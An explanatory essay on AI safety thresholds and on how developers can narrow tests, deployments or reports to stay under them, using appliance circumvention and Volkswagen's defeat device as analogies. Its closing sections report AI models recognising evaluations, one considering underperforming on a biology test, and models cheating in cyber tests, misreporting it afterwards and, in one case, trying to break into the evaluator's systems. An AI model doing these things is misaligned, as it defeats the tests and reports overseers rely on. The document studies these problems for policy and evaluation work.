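# Partitioning evaluations and deployments to meet AI safety thresholds

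## How a safety threshold turns a measurement into a duty

In AI policy, a safety threshold is a stated level of some measured quantity at which a developer takes on extra duties. The quantity may be the computation used to train a model, the model's skill at a dangerous task, or the company's revenue. A developer above the threshold must add safeguards, run more tests, report to an authority or hold back a release, while one below it has far fewer duties and sometimes none. AI companies set such thresholds in their own safety policies, and the European Union and several US states have put them into law.

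Any such threshold gives a developer a reason to stay under it. One way is to build or release something less dangerous. Another is partitioning, which means dividing or narrowing what the developer counts, tests, deploys or reports so that it does not cross the threshold, without a matching fall in risk. Suppose a bridge has a limit of 20 tonnes per lorry, and a haulier splits a 30-tonne load evenly between two lorries (ignoring the weight of the lorries themselves). If they cross an hour apart, the bridge never carries more than 15 tonnes at once, so splitting the load has reduced the risk. If they cross together, each lorry is within the limit but the bridge still carries all 30 tonnes.

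### Five elements

A threshold test is a rule that attaches a duty or restriction to a measured quantity once it crosses a stated line. It has five elements:

- the unit counted, which might be one model, one training run or one company (on the bridge, one lorry);
- the quantity measured (weight);
- the line (20 tonnes);
- the duty that follows for anyone over the line (take another road);
- the report that proves compliance (a weighbridge ticket).

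A developer can partition at any of five points. It can split the unit the threshold applies to, weaken the measurement, interpret the threshold in its own favor, describe a deployment so narrowly that the duty no longer applies, or choose which results to report.

### A capability threshold in a company's own policy

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The most common concerns were cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and help with biological weapons.

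OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all five elements. Its unit is a deployment rather than a model. OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release. It also applies the framework to systems that act on their own over many steps if they substantially advance the state of the art, even when only its staff use them. The framework also covers significant changes to how an existing model is deployed, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or letting customers train it further.

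The quantity is the model's ability in a dangerous field. OpenAI estimates it with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can carry out harmful work or help a person do so. Some are automated, with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. In the slower ones, experts attack the model or researchers run laboratory studies with it.

OpenAI states its thresholds in words, at two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach High is by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems with no human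 involved.

At High, OpenAI must have security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. For High cyber capability, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale deployment inside the company. At Critical, the 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the higher standard. Staff compile a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of OpenAI leaders. For major deployments, the company also publishes the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary.

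A safety threshold describes what people could do with a model, but the tests produce scores, so someone has to judge whether a model with those scores has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes that judgment from all the evidence, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. Relying on judgment is sensible, since a benchmark score is a poor measure of how likely a terrorist is to succeed in a laboratory. It also means that the developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results.

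In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a model called Astra. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and, in *Path to Astra*, placed the model at Critical, with stronger safeguards to follow. Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was under way, so the duties described above may change.

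### What a test covers

A capability score applies to a particular version of a model tested under particular conditions. The model version, settings, tools, tasks, effort and time together make up the evaluation scope.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It matters because a low score can come from a poor test as well as from a weak model. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to testing with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. It still treats any single result as a lower bound on what users may later get out of the model. Only seven of the twelve policies METR compared contained a commitment to full elicitation.

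A mitigation is a safeguard, such as refusal training or an input filter, that limits what users can obtain from a model. The model usually retains the ability, so a test with mitigations in place measures both the ability and the safeguards. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that a mitigation blocked its use.

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Developers save many of them, and an early one may lack abilities that the released model has.

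A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Most outsiders have little other information about the model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer may also meet its legal duty to publish a transparency report by including the required information in a system card.

### A compute threshold in law

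Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one calculation on numbers with a fractional part. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that training compute is a total rather than a speed, like the distance a car has covered. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days.

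The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The threshold counts the cumulative computation used to train a model, including computation outside the main training run. According to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above the threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and a model with those capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk. This classification brings further obligations under Article 55, which include evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. Article 52 also requires the provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the condition for this classification.

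A model above the threshold is only "presumed" to pose systemic risk, so its provider may argue that the model's actual capabilities pose none, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer that kept its count at 9 × 10^24 would avoid the automatic presumption, but the Commission could still designate its model if officials knew to examine it.

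The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the threshold is set to capture the most advanced models. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held, a developer could match today's 10^25 FLOP model in eighteen months with a quarter of the compute, well below the threshold, without partitioning anything. Article 51 therefore also lets the Commission amend the threshold.

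### The score, the line and the real risk

Some notation helps distinguish the measured score from the danger it is meant to track. Let S be the score of the configuration the developer tests, meaning a model version with its settings, tools and safeguards. Let T be the safety threshold. The developer passes if S is below T.

Real risk, R, depends on every configuration in use:

R = the sum, over every configuration c in use, of P(c) × H(c)

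P(c) is the chance that configuration c leads to severe harm. It rises with the configuration's ability and the number of people who can reach it, and it also depends on their intentions. H(c) is the size of that harm. The risk adds up over all configurations, but the test covers only one.

Take an invented developer with three configurations in use and a line at T = 50.

| Configuration | Score if tested | Who can reach it |
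|---|---|---|
| Chat version, with refusals and no tools | 30 | The public |
| Programming version, with tools and hours of working time | 60 | Business customers |
| Internal version, without refusals | 70 | Employees |

The developer passes if it tests the chat version, where S is 30, but the duty applies if it tests the programming version, where S is 60. R is the same in both cases because the same people use the same three configurations. If the developer instead withdraws the programming version and locks the internal one away, it can still report a score of 30, but R falls.

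Partitioning either lowers S or removes the duty to measure it, and leaves R unchanged. Removing the duty works even when the test is strong. If a rule covers only models offered to outsiders, the internal version in the table never receives an official score. The same applies to a compute threshold, where S is the number of operations the developer attributes to one model. If the developer counts one training effort as two models, each may fall below T while customers use the same system as before.

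The formula is crude because it treats configurations as separate, although an attacker can combine two of them or try each in turn until one works. Both possibilities make the untested configurations matter more than the sum suggests. No one can calculate R with much confidence either, which is a large part of why regulators use S. A low S beside a high R does not prove partitioning, because the testers may have tried hard and missed something.

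### Why regulators and companies use thresholds anyway

Counting training operations takes far less work than estimating R afresh for every model, which requires experts, laboratory studies and a long argument. A developer can estimate its training compute before it starts, so it knows which duties to expect, and an authority can verify the figure afterwards. Because training a frontier model costs millions of dollars, a high threshold also leaves out small companies, universities and individual researchers, whose models are less likely to be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sets out these advantages and concludes that a compute threshold should work as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a procedure for updating it.

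Capability thresholds are tied more closely to the danger but are less simple. They are still useful inside a company because engineers can prepare safeguards for a stated capability level before a model reaches it.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI wants common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human ability, preferably based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity threshold would be easy to state but, for now, hard to check, because OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The company says it released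 the figures to help build a shared measure of progress.

### The rules in force at the end of 2026

Four laws matter most for what follows. In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened its registration portal, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* guide. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. SB 315 adds independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*.

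There is no comprehensive federal counterpart. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to a sponsor's later summary, the bill would let more protective state laws stand.

The New York and California laws set thresholds for both computation and revenue, as Davis Polk points out. A model counts as a frontier model above 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and the heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both laws require these large developers to describe how they define and assess their own thresholds and to comply with the frameworks they publish, but neither law sets a level of biological or cyber capability. In New York, a large developer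 that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The state can therefore enforce a capability threshold that the developer wrote, chose the tests for and was the first to interpret.

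## When narrowing a test is legitimate and when it is circumvention

No developer can test every version of a model with every tool and setting, so a narrow test is not in itself evidence of evasion. Distinguishing legitimate narrowing from circumvention requires a definition, and household appliance regulation has an unusually exact one.

In the European Union, ecodesign rules set minimum energy efficiency for products such as refrigerators and washing machines, and energy labels show buyers how each model performs. Both depend on harmonised standards, test procedures that laboratories across Europe carry out in the same way. After the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which cars met emission limits in the official test but exceeded them on the road, the EU funded ANTICSS (Anti-Circumvention of Standards for better market Surveillance), a project on whether appliance makers could do something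 similar. It ran from 2018 to 2021 with 19 partners in eight countries, who approached 278 experts from industry, public authorities, laboratories and campaign groups and collected 39 suspicious cases.

### Three routes to a better result

The project's final report, Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021), defines circumvention as designing a product, or prescribing test instructions, so that the product changes "specifically in the test situation" and gets a better result. The result can be any figure that the rules regulate or that appears in the product's documents. The report gives three routes:

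- Automatic detection: the product recognises that it is under test and changes its performance.
- Preset or manual alteration: someone sets the product up differently for the test. One dishwasher maker told laboratories, but not customers, to take out a rack and split the cutlery basket, which made room for more dishes.
- Short-lived performance: the product runs efficiently for the period in which an authority is likely to test it, or for a set number of cycles, and then changes. The software that makes the change is already in the machine when the customer buys it.

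All three have counterparts in AI. A model might detect an evaluation and hold back, or a developer might switch off a tool before the testers arrive. A developer could also launch a chatbot with a strict filter that it plans to loosen after the review. ANTICSS would not count this last case as circumvention if a later software update loosened the filter, because it treats updates separately. That exclusion makes sense for a refrigerator, but almost every change to a model that runs on its developer's own servers is an update, so an AI rule would need to cover planned updates.

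The EU already had a narrower ban on circumvention. A clause in the 2019 ecodesign regulations for dishwashers, refrigerators, displays and several other products forbids suppliers to sell products that can detect a test and automatically alter their performance during it to reach a better declared figure. Graulich, Rüdenauer and colleagues reproduce the clause in *Circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling regulation and standards*.

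That wording covers only automatic detection. It does not cover a technician who removes a dishwasher rack on the maker's instructions, because the machine has detected nothing. Oeko-Institut concluded in 2021 that misusing test instructions in this way was against the spirit of the law but not yet illegal, and recommended extending the ban to all three routes. According to *ANTICSS*, the European Commission's CORDIS page on the project, most of the circumvention the project found involved preset or manual alterations. An AI rule with the same wording would apply to a model that recognises its evaluation but not to an engineer who turns off a tool.

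### The refrigerator clock

Some of the suspicious products did not fit the definition because they kept a slight advantage outside the laboratory. One refrigerator had a digital clock that lit up whenever someone opened the door and went dark after 24 hours with the door shut. The standard test involves no door openings, so the clock stayed dark throughout. In a kitchen, where people open the door every day, it stays lit almost all year.

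The clock drew 2.1 watts. Oeko-Institut assumed that the owners were away for 20 days a year, so the clock would run for the other 345 days and use about 17 kilowatt-hours. The test had measured 169 kilowatt-hours a year, so the refrigerator's true consumption was about 10% higher, enough to move it down one energy class.

The clock also switched off outside the laboratory when the owners went on holiday, and the user manual explained the setting, so the function was not built only for the test. ANTICSS calls this a jeopardy effect, meaning that a loophole or weakness in the rules allows a distorted test result that does not meet the definition of circumvention. In such cases the advantage also occurs in ordinary use, but only in theory or very rarely. When a laboratory confirmed the effect in a particular model, the project classed that model as "borderline to circumvention" rather than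 treating the result as a breach of the law.

### What falls outside both terms

Plain non-compliance is the easiest to distinguish from circumvention. A non-compliant product fails the standard test or has a wrong or missing label, so an authority can find the fault by following the usual procedure. The project needed modified tests to find circumventing products because they pass that procedure.

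When a standard test does not represent real use, the fault is in the test. Laboratories test vacuum cleaners with artificial dust and washing machines with fixed loads so that different laboratories can get the same result from the same machine. Graulich and colleagues accept that such conditions will never match every household, and they do not blame manufacturers for the difference. Similarly, an AI developer might run a standard multiple-choice biology test exactly as written, even though the results are weak evidence of whether the model could help someone in a laboratory. That developer has not circumvented the test, and the remedy is a better test. The refrigerator clock is a harder case because the test was also unrepresentative, but the product had a feature that benefited from this weakness.

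A golden sample is an unusually good unit that a maker submits for testing instead of a typical one. Tait and Spiliotopoulos, in *Approaches to address circumvention of ecodesign and energy label requirements*, point out that regulators have to accept advanced prototypes because a company needs approval before full production starts, and that suppliers can exploit this. The nearest AI equivalent is testing one checkpoint and releasing another.

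Finally, a company can design a product so that the regulation does not apply to it. ANTICSS at first listed such products as a subject to examine when defining circumvention, but its final report excludes them from the definition. A developer does something similar when it plans a training run to finish just below a compute threshold.

Partitioning is therefore a broader term than circumvention. Substituting a checkpoint or planning a training run to stay under the threshold can leave the real risk unchanged without anyone altering the product for its test. The appliance definitions do not settle these cases, but the reasoning behind those definitions helps in judging them.

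### Four questions for an AI test

That reasoning leads to four questions about any limit on an AI evaluation:

1. Does the advantage appear only in the test?
2. Is there a technical or safety reason for the limit?
3. Does the developer disclose the limit?
4. Does real exposure fall with the measured score?

The main difference between circumvention and a jeopardy effect is whether the advantage appears only in the test. This criterion also keeps useful features from being classed as circumvention. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes international test standards, distinguishes devices that normally work only during a test from automatic controls that help the user and run both in tests and in ordinary use. Tait and Spiliotopoulos quote this guidance with approval, but they also cite the energy researcher Alan Meier's warning that sophisticated controls are also the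 root of circumvention.

The question about reasons comes from the rules on test instructions. A manufacturer may need to tell a laboratory how to install a machine safely or how to get repeatable results. ANTICSS objects to such instructions only when they apply to laboratories alone, improve the result and have no understandable justification. An AI developer can also have good reasons to test a model on an isolated network or cap the length of a run.

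Disclosing a limit lets others judge the reason for it, but does not make it harmless. The international standard for refrigerators does not generally treat an energy-saving device that works only in restricted conditions as circumvention, as long as the maker declares how it operates. One oven's manual, however, contained a yoghurt recipe that called for removing the shelf guides. The oven standard required laboratories to take out parts that the manual described as inessential, so the recipe gave the oven a larger official volume. ANTICSS classed the model as borderline even though the maker had hidden nothing.

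Exposure, meaning whether the real risk R falls along with the score S, is the question closest to the purpose of a safety threshold. The refrigerator clock shows why the other three questions are not enough. Its advantage was not confined to the test, had a sensible purpose, and was explained in the manual, but the household's electricity use was still well above the measured figure.

### Three hypothetical cases

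Suppose three developers each have a model that scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and the threshold is 50. Each developer adopts a different limit and discloses it in full.

| Question | Filter that is also on in the product | Tool disabled only for the test | Release to vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage only in the test? | No | Yes | No |
| Technical or safety reason? | Yes, it blocks harmful requests | Possibly, if the tool could cause damage during testing | Yes, fewer people can misuse the model |
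| Disclosed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does exposure fall? | Yes, if every user gets the filter | No | Yes, if the vetting works |

The filter lowers the model's score from 60 to 30. The lower score fairly measures what customers can obtain, as long as all of them get the filtered version and the testers tried seriously to get around the filter. If business customers can turn the filter off, the lower score does not apply to them. Where the safety framework's threshold is based on what the model itself can do, the developer has to test without the filter and use the score of 60.

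The second developer's product can search scientific databases, and its score falls to 40 when the testers disable the search tool. Customers still have the tool, so their exposure is unchanged. A safety reason could justify cutting the model off from live systems during the test, but the testers could then give it a copy of the databases on an isolated machine. If they have no such copy, the developer can still publish the 40 as a score without tools, but it cannot use that score to show that the product is below the threshold.

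The same case can arise innocently if the developer tested the model in March and added the search tool in June. The test was accurate in March, but the developer is responsible for testing again before the tool goes live.

The third developer leaves the score unchanged but offers the model to 2,000 vetted researchers instead of ten million members of the public, and argues that lighter safeguards are therefore enough. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker if the researchers can share their accounts or build public services on top of the model. Vetting also does little about harm that the model might cause through its own misbehaviour. If the developer later opens access to everyone while relying on the original assessment, this starts to look like circumvention, because the assessment assumed a restriction that no longer exists.

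### Should intent matter?

None of the four questions concerns the developer's intent, but the appliance rules do take intent into account, at least on paper. The 2019 clause covers a product only if it alters its performance "with the aim of" getting a better figure, and the ANTICSS definition has a similar phrase. The EU's 2017 energy labelling regulation is less consistent. Its preamble says test standards should deter both intentional and unintentional circumvention, while its ban applies to products designed to get a better result.

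Tait and Spiliotopoulos, writing for the environmental group ECOS, want the law to forbid unintentional circumvention as well. They argue that an authority can measure a change in performance under test but can't practically prove that the supplier intended it, because the supplier can name any plausible purpose for the feature and call the lower energy use a side effect. Their example is a "smart" controller that saves energy in the laboratory but not in homes, which could be the result of cheating or bad design.

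It can be hard to tell whether a product is circumventing a test, as one television in the ANTICSS tests shows. During the standard test video, in which the scene changes every few seconds, the television dimmed its backlight and its power use fell from about 95 watts to 85. The manufacturer said the function worked with any fast-moving content, such as sport. The laboratory thought it would respond only to the test video, because in its experience nothing on real television moved that fast, but the project could not prove this. The manufacturer had declared 110 watts instead of the lower figure, which it said allowed for variation between individual sets, so the project did not class the model as circumvention.

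The argument for requiring intent is that honest mistakes should not count as circumvention. It is stronger for AI than for appliances because developers have such difficulty knowing whether their tests have brought out everything a model can do. A competent team can test a model for weeks and miss an ability that a customer then finds in an afternoon. A rule based only on effects would treat this team the same as one that stopped testing early on purpose. It could also discourage developers from looking for abilities they had missed, since each discovery would be evidence against them.

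An effects test is also hard to apply in practice, because it needs something to compare the score with. Tait and Spiliotopoulos themselves warn that a definition based on real use is likely to be unenforceable where the test cannot reproduce that use. Nobody can yet list all the ways people will use a new model.

Trade law offers a way between the two. An anti-dumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that a foreign producer sells at an unfairly low price, and exporters sometimes avoid it by altering the product or shipping it through a third country. *Analysis of China's First Anti-Circumvention Determination*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, describes the test that China's commerce ministry applied in a case about optical fibre. The ministry asked whether the pattern of trade had changed, whether the change had a commercial justification, and whether it had weakened the duty. Officials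 consider the exporter's reasons under this test, but they do not have to prove intent. In the EU, the purpose of an anti-circumvention investigation is to extend the existing duty to goods arriving from the third country, whatever their origin, according to Coppo (2023).

American refrigerator rules put more of the burden on the company. A refrigerator under test has to operate as it would in a typical room. If its controls behave differently during the test, the manufacturer must apply to the Department of Energy for a waiver and explain why. An AI regulator could ask the same of a developer whose tested configuration differs from its product, because the developer knows why it disabled a tool and an outsider would struggle to find out.

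For AI thresholds, it makes sense to base a developer's duty to retest on how narrowing the test affects the result, and to consider intent only when deciding penalties. Whatever its motive, a developer that tested a model without its search tool should test again with the tool and add the required safeguards if the score exceeds the threshold. An honest developer loses some time and money, but the public is not left exposed while lawyers argue about intent. Fines and accusations of cheating need evidence that the developer knew how narrowing the test would affect the result and did it for that reason. Without such evidence, an outside critic can fairly write that the test omitted a tool that customers have, but writing that the company omitted it to stay below the threshold is an allegation.

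## Gaps caused by the test's scope and gaps caused by the model's behaviour

When a model scores below a threshold and later proves more dangerous than expected from its score, there are two main explanations. The testers may have tested too little, or the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested.

A scope gap occurs when a test understates risk because the testers left something out, such as a tool, a later checkpoint, harder tasks or another week of work. Whoever sets the evaluation's scope causes the gap. This is usually the developer, but it can also be an outside evaluator with too little access or a regulator whose official test is too narrow. If a wider test of the same model gives a higher score, the original test had a scope gap, and the remedy is wider coverage.

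A behaviour gap occurs when a test understates risk because of how the system responds to being tested. An engineer may build in this response deliberately, or it may emerge from training unintentionally. Testers can find the gap by removing the signs of a test, keeping the task the same, and checking whether the result changes. To fix it, they need a test that the system cannot tell from ordinary use.

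A driving test that excludes motorways has a scope gap. A learner who keeps to the speed limit only while the examiner is in the car creates a behaviour gap, which a longer test with the same examiner would not reveal. Of the three routes to circumvention in the appliance rules, automatic detection creates a behaviour gap, and telling laboratories to remove a dishwasher rack creates a scope gap.

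### Why more tests do not close a behaviour gap

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that every evaluation relies on the assumption that behaviour in testing is informative about behaviour in use. They illustrate this with an imaginary AI coding assistant. The company runs it on 1,000 tests, releases it only if every test is clean, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one prefers to write code with security holes once it is in use.

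Suppose a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, at random. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record is strong evidence that the assistant is aligned. Now suppose a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use and writes insecure code only in real use. It passes every test, as an aligned assistant does, so the odds that the assistant is aligned are still even after 1,000 tests, or after 10,000.

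If the assistant cannot tell tests from real use, it runs the same risk of discovery in both, so the number of tests matters again. An assistant that wrote insecure code once in 10,000 tasks would pass 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and the company could still expect one instance of insecure code in 10,000 uses. Tests that the assistant cannot recognise therefore also need wide coverage.

In most of the historical cases that Kovařík and colleagues collected, people designed the deception, as with smartphones that run faster during popular benchmarks. But in one experiment, digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve, developed a behaviour gap that nobody had designed, without any plan to deceive. The researchers wanted to avoid organisms that copied themselves quickly, so they checked the copying rate during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to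 copy themselves quickly in every episode except those.

### What Volkswagen's software did

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a behaviour gap that a company built on purpose. Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm health, and the United States set much stricter limits on these emissions that applied in full from the 2007 model year. To sell a car there, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The certificate depends on a published laboratory test in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, called a dynamometer.

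Volkswagen later admitted what happened in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice. In about 2006, supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel engine that both met the new limits and attracted enough customers. Engineers working under them instead wrote software to recognise the standard test, using an idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. When other engineers objected at a meeting that autumn, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

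According to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software sensed inputs including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the federal test, the car ran in a mode that met the NOx limit. Otherwise it switched to a mode in which the emission controls were much less effective.

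In the larger 3-litre engines, which Audi developed, the software injected less AdBlue on the road than in the test. AdBlue is a mixture of urea and water that reduces NOx in the exhaust. Using less of it had commercial value because it allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let the car go further between services.

In 2012, parts began to fail in some of the 2-litre cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. To improve detection, they also activated a function that used the angle of the steering wheel, because drivers don't steer when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in new cars and later, during maintenance, in cars already sold.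 Its employees told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars.

US law calls a feature like this a defeat device, meaning a design element that weakens the emission controls in conditions drivers can expect to meet. There are exceptions, such as for elements that protect the vehicle from damage.

### How road measurements exposed it

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. The award was about $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads.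 The team also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. On the five road routes, one emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. On the rollers at California's laboratory, the same two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre, both below the limit of about 0.043. Cold engines could not explain the excess on the road, because the road tests began with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx.

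These results showed a large gap but did not establish its cause. The third car was at or below the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the hilly rural one. Demanding roads could evidently raise emissions sharply, so the gap for the Volkswagens might have arisen because the laboratory test was too gentle. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three vehicles.

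Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. In October 2014 its employees gave the California Air Resources Board several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems. In effect, the company presented a behaviour gap as a scope gap. The board's officials ran further tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against instructions, told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on rollers than on the road. A supervisor admitted to the defeat device on 3 September.

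EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports emissions of up to 40 times the standard for the 2-litre cars and up to nine times for the 3-litre ones, with about 590,000 vehicles affected. On 2 November 2015 Volkswagen said that it had installed no software in the 3-litre engines to alter emissions "in a forbidden manner", but later that month Audi representatives conceded that those engines also contained a defeat device. The company pleaded guilty to three felony counts on 10 March 2017, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, so intent is established in this case.

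### How vehicle testing changed

American regulators already repeated manufacturers' tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to ICCT (2015). Repeating the standard test could not expose software that recognised it. A week after the notice of violation, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to encounter, to look for defeat devices. The agency would not describe the new tests, and an official told reporters that manufacturers "don't need to know" what they were, according to Good Morning America.

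Secrecy of this kind makes a test harder to recognise, but manufacturers cannot prepare for the test and outsiders cannot judge whether it is fair. The EPA partly avoided these problems by keeping the published test and adding undisclosed ones.

The problem was wider in Europe, where only a laboratory test was mandatory until the reform. Diesel cars that met the test's limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre emitted 700 to 800 on average in real driving, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. The Commission attributed this to laboratory tests that did not accurately reflect real driving, which is a scope gap. The average alone does not show how much of the excess came from software that recognised tests.

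The EU's Joint Research Centre says that work on a road test began in 2007, long before the scandal. Road measurements of new models started in April 2016, at first only for monitoring. Since 1 September 2017, new car models have had to pass both a road test with portable instruments and an improved laboratory test.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in the road test, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. Its second step lowered this to the laboratory limit plus a margin for measurement error in the portable instruments. According to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*, a history by an industry association, regulators later cut that margin from 50% to 43%, which puts the road limit at about 114 milligrams per kilometre.

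The Joint Research Centre reports that cars approved under the road test emit substantially less NOx than earlier ones. A road test addresses both gaps because it covers more kinds of driving and removes the rollers and the motionless steering wheel. The route still matters, because one of the Volkswagens met the limit on flat stretches of the long drive to Washington State, where it held a steady 120 kilometres per hour. A road test made up only of such stretches would have missed the car's excess emissions.

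### AI models that recognise tests

AI systems can also recognise tests, although the evidence is much less complete. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues knew of individual cases in which widely used models had correctly identified an evaluation or even its purpose. Recognising a test does not always produce a behaviour gap. In one case, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 identified a test of dangerous biological knowledge and considered scoring below the stated limit, but then submitted the correct answers.

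By 2026 evaluators were describing models' recognition of tests as a routine difficulty. METR (2026) reported "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that the model's reasoning took account of the evaluation environment. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that models were starting to cheat more and to learn when they were under evaluation. Neither account gives a rate or estimates how much recognition changed the scores. Both are good evidence that recognition happens, but they do not show that any particular model has stayed below a threshold because of it.

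### AI models that cheat in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured cheating more systematically in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which analyses its cyber tests. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system, within set rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks those rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label does not imply an intention to deceive.

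AISI used a second AI model to search the records of each attempt for cheating, after checking that model against examples that staff had identified by hand. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

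Asking the models about the cheating afterwards was unreliable. They did not consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

Cheating can have consequences outside the test. During one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

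This kind of cheating usually raises a model's score, which overstates what the model can do. It is not always a behaviour gap, since a model that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may also take them in deployment. Evaluators can understate risk if they correct for cheating by marking these attempts as failures, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly.

AISI says its staff review the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. The review takes time, and AISI warns that pressure to work quickly could make it difficult.

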